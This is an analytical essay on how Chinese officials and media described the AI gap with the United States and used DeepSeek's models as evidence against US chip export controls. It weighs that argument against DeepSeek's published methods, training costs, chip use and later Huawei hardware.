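Officials may have published these assessments because they believed them, or because a gap with the United States helps to justify more spending. Tan's lecture contains evidence for both. Right after giving his figures on frontier papers, he called for a new centre for basic AI research, built to the highest international standards. The Academy, whose own standard had produced the fivefold gap, would have been an obvious candidate to run it. But Tan also warned the legislators of a bubble. He said that local governments and venture capital funds had rushed into AI unrealistically, and some organisations had hyped it for improper gain. That warning would be odd in a simple request for money, though it would suit an argument for moving money from start-ups to basic research.

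Zhang and Wang (2019), of the State Council's Development Research Center, made a similar case. They put insufficient investment in basic research first in their list of China's shortcomings relative to the United States. They also advised the government to set a rational short-term goal for its AI policy, which suggests restraint. Xi, too, followed his remarks on the gaps with a call for policy support, including tax and fiscal measures. He did not need to lobby anyone, so he was using the gaps to give officials a reason to carry out a policy he already favoured.

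ISTIC's record is more consistent with candour. Every year it reports that the gap has shrunk, which weakens any appeal to urgency. In October 2025 it also counted 76,271 highly cited papers from China across all fields, 11 fewer than from the United States (Liu Yin, *重磅报告发布!我国保持多个世界第一*, 2025). ISTIC could have called that a tie if it were determined to put China first, or chosen a measure with a wider gap if it wanted to alarm the government.

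Elsevier's citation scores and Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited papers also put the United States ahead, and neither publisher depends on the Chinese science budget. So an interest in funding is a poor explanation for why Chinese officials report a gap at all, but it may have influenced which figures they chose. Tan's comparison of 1,325 to 248 is the most likely example, because Tsinghua's institute had counted a slightly larger number of highly cited AI papers from China than from the United States that year.

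## DeepSeek as evidence against export controls

DeepSeek is an AI lab in Hangzhou and a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. It released two open-weight models: V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, had lost about $600 billion of its market value in a day. Gregory Allen describes both events in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

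Chinese institutions had mostly argued from papers and patents until then. DeepSeek gave them a product that foreigners were using.

### The official argument

The fullest early version of this argument is a Global Times editorial, *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (5 February 2025). "Small yard, high fence" is the US policy of tightly restricting a few technologies. Global Times argued that DeepSeek had "achieved a breakthrough under low computational power", and that this confirmed the paradox of "sanctions driving innovation". It cited the American economist Tyler Cowen for the view that the chip ban had delayed China's access to hardware but forced the development of more efficient alternatives. The point about delay is a concession, because delay was one of the ban's aims.

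China Daily mostly quoted experts from state institutes. *Chinese startups giving more Western peers run for money* (Cheng, 2025) quotes Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences as saying that DeepSeek had bypassed the American "chip trap". Cheng also interviewed DeepSeek's chatbot and repeated its output about a photonic computer in Hefei and an alliance of 278 Chinese suppliers. This part of the article is not reliable evidence, because chatbots often invent such details and DeepSeek's own papers describe training on Nvidia chips.

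Eight days later, Fan (2025) quoted trade researcher Bai Ming in *DeepSeek's rise heralds seismic change in AI landscape*. Bai called American containment "completely futile" and predicted that it would push Chinese companies to innovate more. In this article, however, Wang Peng acknowledges that the United States leads in basic AI research, chips and algorithms.

On 7 March 2025, CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, asked China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, about DeepSeek and competition with the United States. He replied that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025). He also listed Chinese achievements, starting with the atomic bomb and ending with DeepSeek.

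Some officials were more careful. On 29 January 2025 the media office of the government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, published an essay that criticised both triumphalism and excessive pessimism about Chinese technology. Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* quotes the essay's advice to "leave the narrow prism of triumphalism".

By July 2026 the emphasis had changed. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the comparison with the Soviet satellite that started the space race, and presented DeepSeek as a public good that developing countries could use freely. Its main objection to chip restrictions was that they widen the global digital divide, and it barely argued that they had failed. DeepSeek itself is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's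 account of that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

The texts of early 2025 combine three claims: that DeepSeek's methods were real innovations, that export controls failed to keep a Chinese lab from getting near the frontier, and that the controls sped up Chinese innovation. The first claim does not imply either of the others.

### Whether the methods were new

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). It is a "mixture of experts", in which a router scores many small sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one that handles every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper on hardware, gives the training computation as about 250 billion operations per token,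 compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

DeepSeek did not invent this design. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it to earlier work, including Google's GShard in 2020, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden development. DeepSeek's contribution was a better way to divide work among the experts. Routers tend to overload a few experts, and developers usually correct this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their output gets.

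A second method saves memory. While a model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek compresses them into one short list per token. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 7 gigabytes instead of about 52.

R1's main advance was in learning to reason by trial and error. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded the correct ones. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

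advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, and the group average replaces the second model that the older standard method usually trains. Training an early version, R1-Zero, this way without any worked examples raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

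China Daily's claim that R1 was "on a par" with OpenAI in mathematics was accurate. The final R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 to 75.7) and on a test of factual knowledge (30.1 to 47.0).

CSIS accepts that the innovations are real. American university researchers had reproduced some of the results by early 2025. Some of the methods were new, while US companies had discovered others independently and kept them secret.

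OpenAI raised a different objection: DeepSeek might have trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since by 2024 the web contained a lot of text from ChatGPT, and a model could have learned to identify itself that way from there. Distillation could explain some of V3's skill, but not its savings in memory and computation, which come from its design.

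### The cost of training V3

China Daily wrote that R1 matched its rivals at "a fraction of the cost". The figure that most people had in mind comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Teaching the model to handle long texts took another 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. R1 required 147,000 more, or $294,000 at the same assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so the two models together come to less than $6 million.

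DeepSeek stated that the sum excludes its earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries. CSIS says the sum omits the final adjustments too, but DeepSeek counted them.

At the other extreme, CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times the $5.6 million figure. That isn't the cost of V3 either, because the servers also supported other models and High-Flyer's trading. SemiAnalysis also relied on anonymous sources for its estimate of the chips. The $5.6 million is good evidence that DeepSeek trained efficiently, but it doesn't show how much another company would have to spend to get to the same point.

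### Which chips DeepSeek used

| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell to China | DeepSeek's or High-Flyer's use |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | until October 2022 | over 10,000 bought by mid-2022; later used for small experiments before R1 |
| H800 | until October 2023 | 2,048 for V3 and 512 for R1 |
| H100 | never | 10,000, according to SemiAnalysis |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the first controls. DeepSeek has not published when it bought its H800s, but if it bought them before October 2023, it broke no US rule. The controls did bar H100 sales to China, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to conceal any it had. CSIS notes that some Chinese media also reported that DeepSeek used H100s for R1. V3's design suits the H800 so well that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on H800s, but this doesn't rule out that it also had H100s.

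"Low computational power" is therefore a relative term. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned as many as 10,000 A100s in mid-2022. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 200,000 H100s in a single cluster by early 2025, nearly a hundred times the number of chips that trained V3.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagreed that chips hardly mattered. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS also cites his remark that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same results, and attributes this to using H800s instead of H100s. That is doubtful, because the H800's main handicap is slower links between chips, and DeepSeek reported that it had kept nearly all of the resulting delay from slowing its training. Liang may have been comparing Chinese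 and foreign training methods.

### Whether the controls failed

Allen responds that the first controls failed because of a mistake. The October 2022 rule banned chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. US officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, because designing a new one normally takes years. They did not know that Nvidia could slow the links of a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses built into it. Nvidia was soon selling the modified chip in China as the A800, and the H800 followed with minor re-engineering. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, although not all of that was for AI chips.

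On this account, V3 is evidence against a badly drafted rule that the United States had already replaced. Allen argues that the controls still constrain China. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users in early 2025, which he attributes to a shortage of chips, though the company blamed cyberattacks. He also expects the gap in compute to matter more as American companies train on ten or a hundred times as much and apply DeepSeek's published methods to their larger clusters. He thinks the controls can only slow China, not stop it, and that even this depends on preventing large-scale smuggling, which was under way by early 2024.

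The Chinese reply is that domestic chips will fill the gap. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei told People's Daily in June 2025 that his company's chips were a generation behind American ones but that there was "no need to worry". He said Huawei could make up the difference by linking many chips together. The Star's *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face* (2026) quotes a Huawei scientist named Liao, who argued that each side must build its own complete supply chain to survive. He urged Chinese chipmakers and model developers to support each other against sanctions.

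This argument differs from the one in Global Times. If efficient methods had made scarce compute unimportant, China would have little need for a costly programme to replace Nvidia. In February 2025, Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering called computing power a necessary condition for solving AI problems, and in 2026 ISTIC listed high-performance compute among China's weaknesses.

### V4 and Huawei

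DeepSeek's next major model, V4, tested both sides' predictions. The company released a preview on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and can handle a million tokens at once. At that length, it needs 27 percent of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Headlines soon described V4 as a Chinese-chip model, including EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), on the city government's website. The headline of Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) described V4 as "built on Chinese chips", but the text described it as adapted to run on Huawei's Ascend processors. The difference matters because running a finished model is much easier than training one. In its technical report, DeepSeek wrote that it had validated one technique, a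 way of overlapping computation with communication between the model's experts, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips.

Huawei's hardware can do some training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes using a Huawei cluster to post-train the V4 models, which means adjusting them after the main training run. Post-training accounted for only 0.2 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3, although the share has probably grown since. Graylin and colleagues say the Chinese company Zhipu went further and trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

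Zhipu was unusual. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Chinese labs still did most of their frontier training on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they used through partners abroad, and that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. Huawei was showing a system that links up to 8,192 of its chips. Such clusters can speed up training but do much less to make each answer cheaper, because a weaker chip still needs more time or energy for the same calculations.

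Graylin concluded that the controls put Chinese labs at a measurable disadvantage and that the labs are not fully getting around them in developing frontier models. He also thinks the labs have now adapted to the shortage, so tightening the controls further would achieve less.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese models so far don't seem to be falling further behind, as they should be if the controls have a growing effect. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models of early 2025 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, a lag of roughly half a year. In 2026, two and a half years after the United States stopped sales of the H800, DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months.

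Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026. If it used the same source as in earlier years, the figure compares ratings on Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. A percentage gap between these ratings means little, because a model's predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference in points. With a top rating of around 1,500, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and under the standard formula people would prefer the American model's answer 56 percent of the time. R1 had shared first place in one version of the Arena ranking in January 2025, so China had slipped a little on this measure.

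Both figures are out of date. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since March. Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead when US labs hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The small gap does not settle whether the controls work. If Chinese labs keep up by renting Blackwell chips abroad, their success is evidence that the controls leak, but it is weak evidence of how the labs would do without those chips. Critics would answer that any real policy has leaks, and that this one was supposed to prevent such workarounds. That seems right as a judgment of the current policy, which has made Chinese AI more expensive but has not kept it far from the frontier.

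### Whether controls speed up Chinese innovation

Global Times and Wang Yi went further and credited the restrictions with causing breakthroughs. The argument also has supporters abroad. CSIS quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor in the United States, who wrote that the restrictions had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. Testing this would require comparing China's actual progress with the progress it would have made if it could buy any chip. Nobody can observe the latter, so the available evidence is indirect.

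The controls clearly influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, and this is the best evidence for the claim. Zhao and colleagues report that Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between H800s from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US rules, and that DeepSeek designed V3 around the slower links. V3's expert subnetworks are on different servers, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek scheduled both to happen at once and limited each token to four servers.

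They also made that work necessary. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data, which left fewer for training. Some of the work would have helped on unrestricted chips too, because H100 systems also have slower connections between servers than within them.

American labs are the closest comparison group, since they had unrestricted access to chips. They were also pursuing efficiency and had independently found some of DeepSeek's methods. CSIS cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and regards DeepSeek's gains as a continuation of that trend. High-Flyer had also worked on efficient computing before the controls existed. This suggests that DeepSeek would have done much of the same research without the controls, but the comparison is imprecise because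 American labs also had more money and different staff.

CSIS offers its own counterfactual, that without the controls China might already be ahead in AI, but this is no easier to test. Chinese engineers would certainly have had more time for other research, since Graylin found that they now spend much of their time adapting models to domestic chips.

The claim is more plausible for chips than for models. In the same Asia Society report, Triolo expects Moonshot to keep its main training on Nvidia hardware as long as it can get enough. Without the controls, most Chinese labs would presumably do the same, and Huawei would have fewer customers to learn from. But the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips, so Huawei has lost access to the best ones, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese contacts told Graylin that a usable domestic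 version was about five years away.
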